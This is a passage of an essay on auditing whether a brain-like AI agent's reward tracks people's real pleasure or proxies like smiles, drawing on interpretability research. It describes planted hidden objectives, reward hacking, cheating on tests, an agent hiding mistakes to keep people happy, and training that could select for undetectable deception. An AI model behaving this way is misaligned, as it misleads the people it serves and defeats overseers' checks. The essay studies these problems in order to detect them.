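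*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, an essay on the origins of human kindness, adds that cooperation is hard without such a model. Two people carrying a table usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each has some idea of what the other would prefer. A servant needs the same idea to carry a table with a despot, even one he hates. The essay concludes that kindness requires only one more component, which makes the simulated person's satisfaction rewarding, and that an AI good at following instructions already has most of the machinery it would need.

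The essay concedes that people seem to simulate each other partly by relying on the similarity of their brains, which an AI would lack, but replies that language models sometimes simulate people decently despite their very different architecture. However, the servant understands the despot's wishes perfectly well and does not care about them. Likewise, an auditor who found a clear concept of approval in the world model couldn't conclude from this that the reward uses it.

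A more general argument comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as *The Pragmascope Idea* sets it out, makes three claims:

- Parts of the world mostly affect distant parts through a small amount of summary information.
- Many kinds of mind come to use those summaries.
- The summaries match things and concepts that people recognise.

Anyone who knows the temperatures of two objects can predict which will warm up when they touch, without knowing what each molecule is doing. Wentworth holds that most human concepts work like temperature. If he is right, an agent that starts from random weights should learn roughly our concept of approval because it is useful, and an auditor could expect to recognise it.

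In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) hoped for an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in an environment and write them down in a standard format. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten people work full-time on this research programme, and much of the output it lists is theory. Agreement between today's AI systems is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because most of them learned from the same human text and pictures.

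Both arguments are also stronger for some columns of Ruth's table than for others. Her relief affects how she sleeps tonight, and her opinion of the doctor affects where she goes next year. What she would think if she knew about the melanoma affects nothing until somebody tells her, so a predictor gains little by working it out in advance.

### Why there may be nothing to find

Wentworth also gave a well-known reason to doubt that the search will succeed, in *The Pointers Problem*. People care mostly about latent variables, which are things they infer and never observe directly. Someone who wants other people to be happy wants them to actually be happy, including people he will never meet, and he would not be satisfied if they only looked happy. But "happy" is a variable in his own model of the world. The problem is to say which things in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond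 to that variable, and what "correspond" means.

Sometimes the intended concept has no counterpart in the world model. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but an AI with a better model of the world has no variable for the happiness of ghosts. The wish has no meaning in the AI's model, and adopting the person's model would make the AI's predictions worse. Wentworth does not think all concepts are like this. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that studying one tree gives information about others.

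Felt pleasure is probably a real thing that a world model could represent, but approval on full information may not correspond to anything definite. Suppose Ruth would forgive her doctor if he confessed in person but not if she learned of the mistake from a lawyer. Then there is more than one answer to what she would think if she knew everything, and the auditors could not find the right variable because their own concept does not specify one.

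Even where a concept corresponds to something, the agent may draw its boundaries differently than we do. If conversations in training nearly always ended once the person was satisfied, the agent might have a single concept that covers both the person's satisfaction and the end of the task. It might also split approval into two concepts, one for approval from people who can switch it off and one for approval from everyone else. Either way, its concepts could predict what people do next in the situations it encountered.

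A learner may also predict well from cues without having much of a model of minds. Researchers have debated for years whether language models do this, using false-belief tests, in which a character misses an event and so believes something untrue. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4 solved about as many newly written false-belief problems as six-year-old children do, but that large models sometimes fail on reworded or altered versions of the standard stories. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) lists a GPT-4 score of 98% for inferring a false belief from what the character had seen, but only 53% for inferring it from what the character did, which is close to chance because each question had two possible answers.

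Those models are old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a more recent survey, reports that frontier models match people on many such tests, but the results remain brittle. A model that correctly states what someone believes does not always act accordingly. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a comparison of 41 open models by Trott and colleagues (2026), which found that larger models are more sensitive to what a character knows. These findings give some reason to expect that a very capable agent would represent other minds, but correct answers alone cannot show an auditor where those representations are.

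### Training a probe and checking it

To find the intended concept in the world model, the auditors need situations in which they already know which parts of approval are present. Ruth's four visits are a small version of the collection they would want, which would have hundreds of examples of each combination so that no part of approval always accompanies another. The labels could again come from actors, or from patients interviewed after learning the truth.

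Choosing the situations is difficult without the detailed model of human emotion that Byrnes would like. He is unsure whether the existing "bits and pieces" would be good enough. The auditors would have to fill the gaps with common sense, and the probe could go wrong in any kind of situation they overlooked.

With labelled situations in hand, they can run each one through the agent, record the activity x in some part of its network, and train a probe. The simplest kind computes

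p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Here x is a list of numbers, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as the probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b until p matches the labels. The weights w also define a direction in the space of possible activity, which researchers often call the model's representation of the concept.

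Zhu and colleagues used probes like this on Mistral-7B, a small open language model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she does not. They followed each version with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained probes to read from the model's activity whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. Because Noor's belief was false in half the stories, a probe that had learned only the facts would do badly at reading what she believed.

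They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between words. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting what Noor believed, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. An auditor who had tried a few heads at random might have concluded that the model didn't represent Noor's belief at all. Trying many heads risks the opposite mistake, because some probe will score well by luck. The auditors should choose the best probe on one set of recordings and score it on another.

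A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples instead of reading what the model has learned. Control tasks test for this by training a probe on meaningless labels. The auditors could assign each person in their recordings to group A or B by coin toss, then train an identical probe to predict the group. The world model cannot contain a concept of group A, so this probe can succeed only by memorising who belongs to it. If the approval probe scores 90% and the control probe scores 87%, the approval probe may only have learned which people tend to be pleased. The 90% would be much stronger evidence that the model represents approval if the control probe scored 52%.

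Another control is to train the probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe still scores 90%, the information was already in the sound and pictures, and the probe didn't need anything the agent had learned. This would be unsurprising if the probe detects smiles, but more worrying if it detects judgements.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model used what their probes had found. Without interference, Mistral-7B got only 33% of one set of false-belief questions right. When they pushed its activity in a direction that their probes associated with a mistaken character, its score rose to 66%. Pushing in a random direction left the score at 33%. However, the push in the probes' direction also lowered accuracy on stories where the character was not mistaken, from 95% to 85%. It may have made the model more likely to answer that people are wrong, as well as helping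 it use the information it had about Noor.

A language model reading stories is only loosely comparable to an agent that learns about people by watching them. A slightly closer comparison is a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict moves in the board game Othello. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), that network came to represent the state of the board explicitly. This supports the view that prediction can lead a network to represent the underlying state that produces its data. But we can check a probe for the Othello board against the actual board, and we have no equivalent way to check a probe for Ruth's opinion of her doctor.

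### Emotion concepts in a language model

The most detailed evidence on feelings comes from Sofroniew and colleagues. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, recorded its internal activity on them, and averaged the activity for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all emotions to get a direction for each one, which they call an emotion vector. Some vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion, so they removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

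The vectors' arrangement resembles the way people rate emotions. The main axis of variation correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is, and another at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Byrnes's circuit would need exactly these two quantities, which is encouraging for a company that wants to find and label them. But the result doesn't surprise Sofroniew and colleagues, who suspect that a simple analysis of the emotion words themselves would show a similar pattern. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that the model understands what any particular person feels.

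A better test held the wording fixed and changed one number. In the prompt, a user writes that she feels great, that her pain has gone, and that she has just taken some Tylenol and would like more. When the dose rose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers of the network. Surface wording cannot explain this increase. The user isn't terrified, and the researchers interpret the activity as the model's assessment of her situation, not her mood. An auditor who had labelled this vector "the other person's fear" would have been wrong, and would probably make the same mistake about Ruth, who is cheerful but in danger.

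Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model keeps track of feelings that people conceal. They wrote dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated to it. They then trained one probe on all of these dialogues to pick the character's emotion from 15 options, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On dialogues it had not seen, the probe identified hidden emotions 76% of the time, and emotions the character left unexpressed while talking about a neutral topic 39% of the time.

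The researchers then ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, although many auditors would already have reported success. The passages that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues. This failure doesn't show that the concept is missing. The model may still represent hidden feelings in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or retrieve them from the earlier text only when they are needed. The researchers did find a separate representation of a "deflected emotion", which is active when, for example, a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make someone angry. A forced smile is a case of the same kind, so this representation might be a better place for an auditor to look.

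Testing a probe on new examples written the same way as its training examples is therefore not enough. The auditors should also apply it, without retraining, to a different kind of material, such as letters if it was trained on video calls, or Japanese faces if it was trained on American ones. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can read what a character believes from the attention heads of models that process both video and text, and it repeats the experiment on a second set of videos. This is evidence that the method works in more than one medium, but a single probe that still worked after a change of medium or culture would be stronger evidence of a shared concept.

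### Whose feeling the concept describes

A probe that reliably detects pleasure might be detecting the agent's own pleasure rather than Zoe's. The two often coincide, since an agent with a social reward will tend to be pleased when Zoe is. To separate them, the auditors need recordings in which Zoe is delighted while the agent's pleasure signal is low, and others in which Zoe is miserable while the agent has just received an unrelated reward. They can check the agent's pleasure signal exactly, because the Steering Subsystem logs it.

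Zhu and colleagues did something similar for belief. They trained a probe to sort each case into one of four combinations of what was true and what the character believed. The probe reached decent accuracy on some attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, so a single head can carry distinguishable information about both.

Using dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, Sofroniew and colleagues compared probes for the current speaker's emotion with probes for the listener's emotion. The directions for the two were nearly at right angles, so an auditor can infer almost nothing about one from activity along the other. The person's anger while she was speaking had much the same direction as the assistant's anger while it was speaking. Replacing the two speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. Claude's representations seem to distinguish the current speaker from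 the other speaker, rather than Claude from everyone else.

This matters for Byrnes's biological design, in which the interoceptive concept finder has to recognise Zoe's pleasure after learning only from the agent's own. If the world model represented her pleasure in a direction unrelated to the agent's own pleasure, the concept finder would not respond to it, and the agent would get no reward from it. If programmers label the concepts by hand instead, separate directions are an advantage, provided the programmers label the right one.

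*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that a language model separates what a character believes from what is true by how it routes information through a shared slot. If an agent's world model represented feelings in the same way, one pattern of activity could stand for Zoe's pleasure or the agent's own, depending on what had been routed there. A probe that read only the slot would detect pleasure but not whose it was.

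### Searching without labels

Probes can find only the concepts that the auditors have thought to label. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limitation. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a long dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f measures how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where x̂ is the rebuilt activity, S penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the penalty's size. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each direction and try to name the concept it represents. If this produced a unique and complete list of the network's basic concepts, the auditors could check whether approval was on it.

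Leask and colleagues tested that hope on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For GPT-2 they compared eight dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 entries. Some entries from a larger dictionary improved the reconstruction when inserted into a smaller one, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information altogether. So an auditor who doesn't find approval in a dictionary can't conclude that the agent lacks the concept.

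Larger dictionaries have a different fault, which is that they can merge several concepts into one entry. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might have nine, including one for "blue square", because describing a blue square with one active entry incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Leask and colleagues found the same kind of merging in GPT-2. They trained another sparse autoencoder on a dictionary's 49,152 entries, and an entry for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". To check that such breakdowns made sense, they gave another language model descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the entry from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

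By the same process, a large dictionary for the company's agent might contain an entry for "grateful patient" and none for gratitude. Retraining the dictionary may also change its entries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title states that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

Leask and colleagues studied only two models and did not examine the very large dictionaries that other groups have built. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task. The auditors might use them mainly to discover a proxy that nobody had listed, such as an entry that responds whenever a conversation ends early. If approval appeared as one entry in one dictionary and as gratitude plus relief in another, neither division would be the correct one, and the auditors would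 do better to check which entries respond differently to Ruth's four visits.

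## Inspecting the link between reward and concept

Suppose the auditors have found two concepts in the agent's world model, "she is smiling" and "she is pleased". Both become active when Zoe praises the agent's work, and the assessor that feeds the social reward responds at the same time. Even if the assessor uses only one of these concepts, the other would still rise and fall with the reward, because smiles and pleasure usually go together. To find out which one the assessor uses, the auditors have to change the activation of one concept inside the agent, hold the other fixed, and see whether the reward changes.

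### Attribution, ablation and interchange

The auditors should work on a copy of the agent with learning switched off, or the assessor might adapt to their experiments. They should also hold the other terms in the inspection map, such as the gate and the arousal, at the values logged in the original episode, so that any change in the reward comes from the assessor.

They replay a meeting with Zoe and record the assessor's output a, along with x, the list of numbers that the assessor receives from the world model. In the simplest design, the output is a weighted sum:

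a = w · x + b

Attribution splits this output into contributions from different concepts. If d is a direction of length 1 that represents a concept, the concept contributes

(w · d)(d · x)

Here d · x measures how active the concept is, and w · d measures how much weight the assessor gives it. The auditors can compute this attribution for hundreds of candidates from a single recording, so it is a good way to decide what to test. It is weaker as evidence because the directions for smiles and pleasure may overlap, in which case attribution counts the overlap twice, and because the formula is exact only if the assessor is this simple.

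Ablation means removing the concept and measuring how far the output falls:

effect = a(x) − a(x without the concept)

The auditors would probably set the concept to its average level over ordinary situations, since the agent might never experience a level of zero.

An interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, copies a concept's level from one recording into another. Suppose Zoe is pleased in recording A but not in recording B. The auditors replay B with its activity changed to

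x_B + (d · x_A − d · x_B)d

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives this formula for language models. The formula changes the activity only along d, so the auditors can insert pleasure into a scene where Zoe keeps a straight face. Removing a concept tests whether it is necessary for the response, and inserting it tests whether it is sufficient.

The world model infers Zoe's pleasure partly from her smile. If the auditors remove the smile at an early stage of processing, "she is pleased" may fade too, and the reward will then fall even if the assessor reads only pleasure. They therefore need to hold "she is pleased" at its recorded level while they remove the smile. They can then repeat the removal without holding anything fixed. The difference between the two results is the smile's influence as evidence of pleasure, which is the influence it ought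 to have.

### Removing the smile, the pleasure and both

In an invented example, the assessor's output is 0.80 when Zoe smiles with pleasure. It falls to 0.30 when the auditors remove the smile concept and hold "she is pleased" fixed, but only to 0.75 when they remove "she is pleased" and hold the smile concept fixed. Similar results in many other scenes would be good evidence that the reward had attached mainly to smiles.

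The auditors would still need to remove both concepts together, because one can stand in for the other. The table shows three assessors, two of which give identical results when the auditors remove one concept at a time.

| How the assessor combines the concepts | Intact | Smile removed | Pleasure removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds separate contributions | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
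| Uses pleasure partly as a backup | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Responds fully to either one | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

With the additive assessor, removing both concepts lowers the output by 0.55, the sum of the separate drops. With the partial backup, the output falls by 0.75. Once the smile is gone, removing pleasure lowers the output by 0.25, five times the drop from removing pleasure alone. The smile still matters more, but the auditors would have badly underestimated the effect of pleasure from separate removals alone.

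The assessor that responds fully to either concept is the most misleading. Removing only the smile doesn't change its output, so an auditor might conclude that it doesn't use the smile. Removing only the pleasure doesn't change the output either. Removing both does, which shows that the assessor was using both. This agent would also find a forced smile as rewarding as a real one, which an auditor could detect by inserting a smile into a scene with no pleasure, since the output would jump to 0.80.

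Some assessors might require both the concept of a smile and the concept of pleasure. Removing either would abolish the response, so an auditor who removed the pleasure concept and saw the response vanish might be reassured. The agent would get no reward from forced smiles, but it would also get none from the pleasure of someone whose face didn't show it.

Backups like these occur in real networks. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on language models in which normally dormant components take over when researchers disable another component. The disabled component then looks unimportant.

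Joint removal works only on routes the auditors know about, and 100 candidate concepts make 4,950 pairs to test. A sensible first step is to remove every concept on the auditors' list at once. If the output stays at 0.40, the assessor is responding to something that isn't on the list.

### From the assessor to the agent's plans

A brain-like design makes some of this inspection easier. The auditors know what a thought assessor takes as input, what its output predicts and which signal corrects it, and they can log all three. The assessor produces one number whose meaning the programmers specified in advance, whereas someone studying a language model has to explain a choice among tens of thousands of possible next words.

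The assessor's input is the hardest part to inspect because it may draw on millions of learned patterns, which keep changing as the agent learns. A clear result about the assessor is also weak evidence of what the agent will do, because the reward affects behaviour only after it has trained the value function and the agent has used that function to choose between plans.

The auditors can repeat the same removals and insertions on the value function while the agent considers a plan. An agent that cares about Zoe's pleasure will still tend to favour plans in which it imagines her smiling, since the smile suggests that the plan has worked. The auditors should therefore hold the imagined pleasure fixed again. If adding only a smile raises the plan's score, the value function has learned to assign value to smiles themselves. This could happen even if the assessor now tracked pleasure perfectly,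 because the value function may retain what it learned earlier in training. The critic and the actor in CoinRun similarly learned different proxies from the same rewards.

The auditors should start with a few fixed plans. In one, the agent tells Zoe about the mistake in her budget, and in another it says nothing and she goes on smiling. The auditors can compare the two plans' scores before and after each intervention. If the agent plans afresh each time, it may produce a different plan, and they won't know whether its values changed or its search took another path. They should also edit only the copy of the concept that the value function reads. Deleting "she is pleased" throughout the world model would make the agent worse at predicting Zoe, and it might change its plan for that reason alone.

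### Experiments on learned reward functions

Nobody has run this procedure on a brain-like agent, but researchers have inspected neural networks that learned to calculate rewards. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained such a network on a simple grid game. An agent earned 1 point for covering a goal square, which appeared in the top left or the bottom right corner. The network learned to reproduce the rewards closely.

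Michaud and colleagues first used a saliency map, which shows how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Applying the true rule required the previous image, which showed where the goal had been, but the network was sensitive mainly to the current one. They guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible anywhere and 1 if not, since a goal disappears from view when the agent covers it. To check, they made images that would not occur in the game. The network's output was close to 1 when there was no goal, and close to 0 when there were two goals, one of which the agent had just reached.

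Michaud and colleagues carried out a complete audit on a tiny scale, using saliency to form a hypothesis and altered inputs to test it. The audit also exposed an attachment that ordinary performance would have hidden, since agents trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a game with two goals. They point out that the fault would become disastrous if the game contained an object that destroyed the goals, because the agent would go straight to it. A social reward that had attached to the absence of visible displeasure might likewise do no harm until the agent found a way to keep unhappy people out of sight.

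In the Atari game Seaquest, a learned reward relied mostly on the score display at the top of the screen. In Breakout, where the display updates one step too late to be useful, the learned reward relied on the ball. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods can reveal problems but cannot guarantee finding them, and might give engineers a false sense of security.

More recent work studies reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Like a thought assessor, a reward model turns a lot of internal activity into a single number. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for inspecting these models. The reward is r = w · h + b, where h is the network's final internal state. Each layer adds something to h, so an auditor can split r exactly into one contribution per component. Nadaf did this for two 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork and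 ArmoRM. In both, the last layer was almost always among the ten largest contributors.

Nadaf then swapped each component's activity between a good answer and a bad one. If attribution reliably identified causes, the components with the largest contributions would also have the largest effects when swapped. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one Skywork example, the last layer had the highest attribution score, 5.60, but the first layer had the largest swapping effect, 30.31. This part of the study used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities. Swapping the first layer also replaces much of the information about which answer the network is reading, so a large effect there is not surprising. The result is still a good reason to check attribution with a causal test.

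In Nadaf's concept tests, adding a direction for "confidence" to Skywork's activity raised the reward by 0.77 per unit, and adding one for "hedging" raised it by 0.71, even though the two qualities are roughly opposite. Both directions probably also contain something more general that the reward model scores highly, such as fluent writing. An auditor who added only a "pleasure" direction and saw the reward rise could therefore wrongly conclude that the reward is attached to pleasure. Adding a "displeasure" direction as well would be a simple check.

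Several groups have used sparse autoencoders to break a reward into named features:

reward ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + constant

*IR³* (2026) presents these terms as a scorecard that a person can audit, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the decomposition into the reward model. For the company's agent, one line of the scorecard might show how much "smile" added to a particular reward. The scorecard has every fault of the dictionary behind it, including missing and merged concepts, and it is still a form of attribution.

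Other work adds interventions. *SAFER* (2025) selects features that differ strongly between the answers people chose and those they rejected, asks GPT-4o which of them concern safety, and tests the selection by making targeted changes to the training data. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) finds features that distinguish normal reasoning from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. It then removes those features' influence on the score. Only interventions like these can show whether the reward depends on a feature, since comparing features just finds those that vary with the reward.

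### When a swap gives a false positive

Interventions can also mislead the auditors. Suppose one direction in the world model, u, varies with Zoe's pleasure but has no effect on the assessor. Another direction, z, strongly affects the assessor but has the same level in both recordings. Makelov and colleagues show that a direction halfway between them, (u + z)/√2, can seem to be the one through which the assessor responds to Zoe's pleasure. If u differs by 2 between the recordings, swapping along the combined direction moves z by 1, even though z was the same in both. The assessor's output changes, and the auditors wrongly conclude that it was responding to Zoe's pleasure.

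Researchers found directions like this in a language model by using a search trained to find whatever produced the desired change in the output. Some other researchers dispute their interpretation of one case, because two parts of a network may each carry real information and normally cancel each other out.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how often a direction found by search has a larger effect than it should. They compared it with swapping the network's entire state at the same place, which involves no search. In one example, a small language model judged whether a film review was positive. Swapping the whole state at the verb, partway through the network, had 9% of the effect of swapping the review itself, while swapping one learned direction there had 86%.

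Part of a model's state can have a larger effect than the whole state if the rest would have pushed the answer the other way. Across six small models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, it changed the answer even though the whole state did not significantly shift it as intended. Most of these changes were small. The main cause was that the search for the direction rewarded larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the search to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. A direction calculated from just the difference between two groups of examples also came close to the whole-state effect on most tasks.

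The company's auditors should therefore choose directions using labelled examples rather than by searching for the one that moves the reward most. They should also swap the assessor's entire input between the same two recordings. If that moves the output by 0.10 but changing only the "pleasure" direction moves it by 0.60, the 0.60 effect does not reflect how the agent normally computes its reward.

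I would not have them throw the larger number away, though.

Inspecting the link can reveal a pathway that could trigger the reward, even if nothing in training did so. An agent that searches for rewarding situations might later find one that triggers the reward through that pathway.

### Audits of planted objectives

The auditors could also test their methods on a model whose hidden goal someone else already knows. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they trained a misaligned language model using a reward model with exploitable faults, then judged auditing techniques by how well each one helped diagnose the problem. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of them detected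 it.

One model and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which generated many varied passages for the model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

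Tools for inspecting the models' internals gave mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the milder training against confession, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they slightly lowered it. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for AI regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator found the model's hidden hostility to regulation in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1. In another, the autoencoder pointed to the format of programming tests, but the investigator did not realise that the model was cheating on them.

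These figures are only a loose guide to the company's agent. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops gradually. The success rate also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest. The investigator could also submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, so an auditor could pass by submitting the whole list of proxies for pleasure, from smiles to informed approval. The company needs to know which proxy the reward has become attached to, and in what proportions if there are several.

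On the other hand, its auditors, unlike the AI investigator, would know where the reward enters the agent and what signal trained each assessor. A closer test would be to train small brain-like agents, some with labels from a smile detector and some with reliable labels for pleasure, and ask auditors to tell them apart without seeing the labels. Success would show that the procedure can work, though not that it would work on a much larger agent, and failure would be a clear warning.

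### Should the company train on what it reads?

If the auditors can read "she is pleased" from the world model, the company may want to use that reading in the reward. Byrnes's designs already do this, either through an interoceptive concept finder that reads the world model and influences the reward, or through a concept that programmers have found and labelled themselves.

Many safety researchers consider interpretability-in-the-loop training dangerous. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky's objection that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the practice "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes thinks they are right about language models, where the same training process can change both the behaviour and the internal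 activity that the detector reads.

Byrnes argues that a brain-like agent differs because it stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors change the world model, and rewards change the value function. If the agent believes that Zoe is unhappy and receives a negative reward, the reward can make it dislike the situation, but does not directly make its concept of unhappiness harder to read.

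In February 2026 Byrnes added a footnote admitting that this was oversimplified. If a deception detector feeds the reward, and the agent already has two ways to deceive, only one of which sets off the detector, the agent will learn to use the other more often. It might also learn undetected deception gradually, if partly hidden deception earned slightly more reward than obvious deception. Byrnes still thinks the arrangement is much less obviously doomed than its equivalent in a language model, because reward cannot directly create the undetectable plan.

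The agent's desires also indirectly affect what its world model learns, by influencing where it looks and whom it talks to. An agent that avoided unhappy people would get less practice at recognising unhappiness. Byrnes agrees that such problems occur in people, and in reply to a comment he says that the human version is not very robust. He is open to the possibility that the whole approach will fail. One commenter doubts that the brain has any such system for something as complicated as caring about another person's mental state.

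*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* offers a broader defence, arguing that all training applies pressure to some imperfect measure and that only experiments can show which measures still work under that pressure. It distinguishes training against a fixed probe from retraining the probe repeatedly as the model changes. A fixed probe may stop working, but researchers can probably train a new one afterwards. Repeated retraining puts pressure on the model to become unreadable by any probe of that kind.

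He also expects these methods to work best when the model has another acceptable way to do well. That is encouraging for the company. If smiles and pleasure fit the training record equally well, a small extra reward tied to the pleasure concept might be enough to make the agent favor pleasure, and the agent would gain little by evading that reward. The argument is much weaker if the agent could earn more by pursuing smiles.

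His critics reply that interpretability is valuable as a held-out test, like exam questions a student has never seen. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's internal activity. If they train on that activity too and the warning signs disappear, they may have nothing left to check. One critic adds that companies will assume a useful method is harmless until somebody proves otherwise. The essay's author answers that interpretability includes many different tools, which may not all fail together, and that he does not yet trust any current lie detector.

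Both sides could accept the company using one reading in the reward and keeping others for the audit. The audit probes would need different training examples and, ideally, a different method, so that whatever made the first reading wrong would be less likely to make theirs wrong too. The company would also have to limit how often it acted on their results. If it discarded every agent that failed the audit and trained new ones until one passed, it would be selecting for agents that pass, whether or not their rewards had attached to people's pleasure.

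## Testing behaviour where cues and mental states disagree

Editing concepts inside a copy of the agent works only if the auditors have found the right concepts to edit. They can also test the agent without editing it, by observing what it does in discordant cases, where the cue and the referent disagree. These cases are rare in ordinary use and nobody labels them when they happen, so the auditors have to stage them.

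### Designing discordant cases

Suppose Zoe agrees to help with the tests. The auditors could set up five situations with her.

| Situation | What the auditors arrange | Agent attached to the cue | Agent attached to Zoe's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced smile | Zoe smiles at a report layout that she finds hard to read | Uses the layout again | Drops it, if it realises she dislikes it |
| Hidden pleasure | Zoe keeps a straight face at a layout that she likes | Drops the layout | Uses it again, if it realises she likes it |
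| Praise from someone misled | Zoe praises a budget containing a mistake that only the agent has noticed | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet if it values her pleasure now, tells her if it values her informed approval |
| Help that she will never discover | The agent can give up some of its own computing time to repair a file that Zoe doesn't know is damaged | Leaves the file alone | Repairs it and saves her a frustrating afternoon |
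| Control over the display | The agent can switch on a video filter that puts a smile on every face in a call | Switches it on | Has no use for it |

The misled-praise test is the only one of the five that separates two mental states from each other, so an agent could pass the other four and still hide its mistakes to keep people happy.

The auditors can't learn how Zoe really feels from the agent's own sensors, but they could ask her which layouts she likes before the agent is involved. If every forced smile came from one actor in one room, the agent could pass the test by recognising the room, so each actor should appear in every combination of smile and feeling.

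Recorded videos would be cheaper than live meetings, but they could not test Approval Reward, because a person in a recording is not thinking about the agent. Stijovic and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on people, where watching someone and interacting with them produce very different patterns of brain activity.

### A two-by-two example

One experiment should cover the forced smile, the hidden pleasure, and the two ordinary cases where Zoe's face matches her feelings. In this invented example, each trial starts with a fresh copy of the agent. The agent presents a report in a new layout, Zoe reacts, and the auditors record whether the agent chooses the same layout next time. The table gives the share of trials in which it does.

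| | Zoe is pleased | Zoe is displeased |
|---|---|---|
| **She smiles** | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **She does not smile** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The effect of the display is the average difference that a smile makes when her feeling stays the same:

display effect = ½ × [(0.9 − 0.3) + (0.7 − 0.1)] = 0.6

The effect of her state is the average difference that pleasure makes when her face stays the same:

state effect = ½ × [(0.9 − 0.7) + (0.3 − 0.1)] = 0.2

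Zoe's smile therefore influences the agent three times as much as her pleasure does. In ordinary use, the auditors would see mainly the top left and bottom right of the table. They would see the agent repeat 90% of the layouts Zoe likes and 10% of those she dislikes, and might attribute the whole 80-point difference to her pleasure.

With 100 independent trials in each cell, the margin of error on either effect is about 0.08, so a state effect of 0.2 would be clearly above zero. The auditors should still report all four numbers, because agents that behave differently can have the same two effects. An agent that scored 0.9 when Zoe was both smiling and pleased, and 0.1 otherwise, would have display and state effects of 0.4 each. So would an agent that scored 0.9 when she was both, 0.5 when she was only one, and 0.1 when she was neither. But the first agent ignores the pleasure of anyone who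 isn't smiling, while the second gives it partial weight.

### What the agent knew

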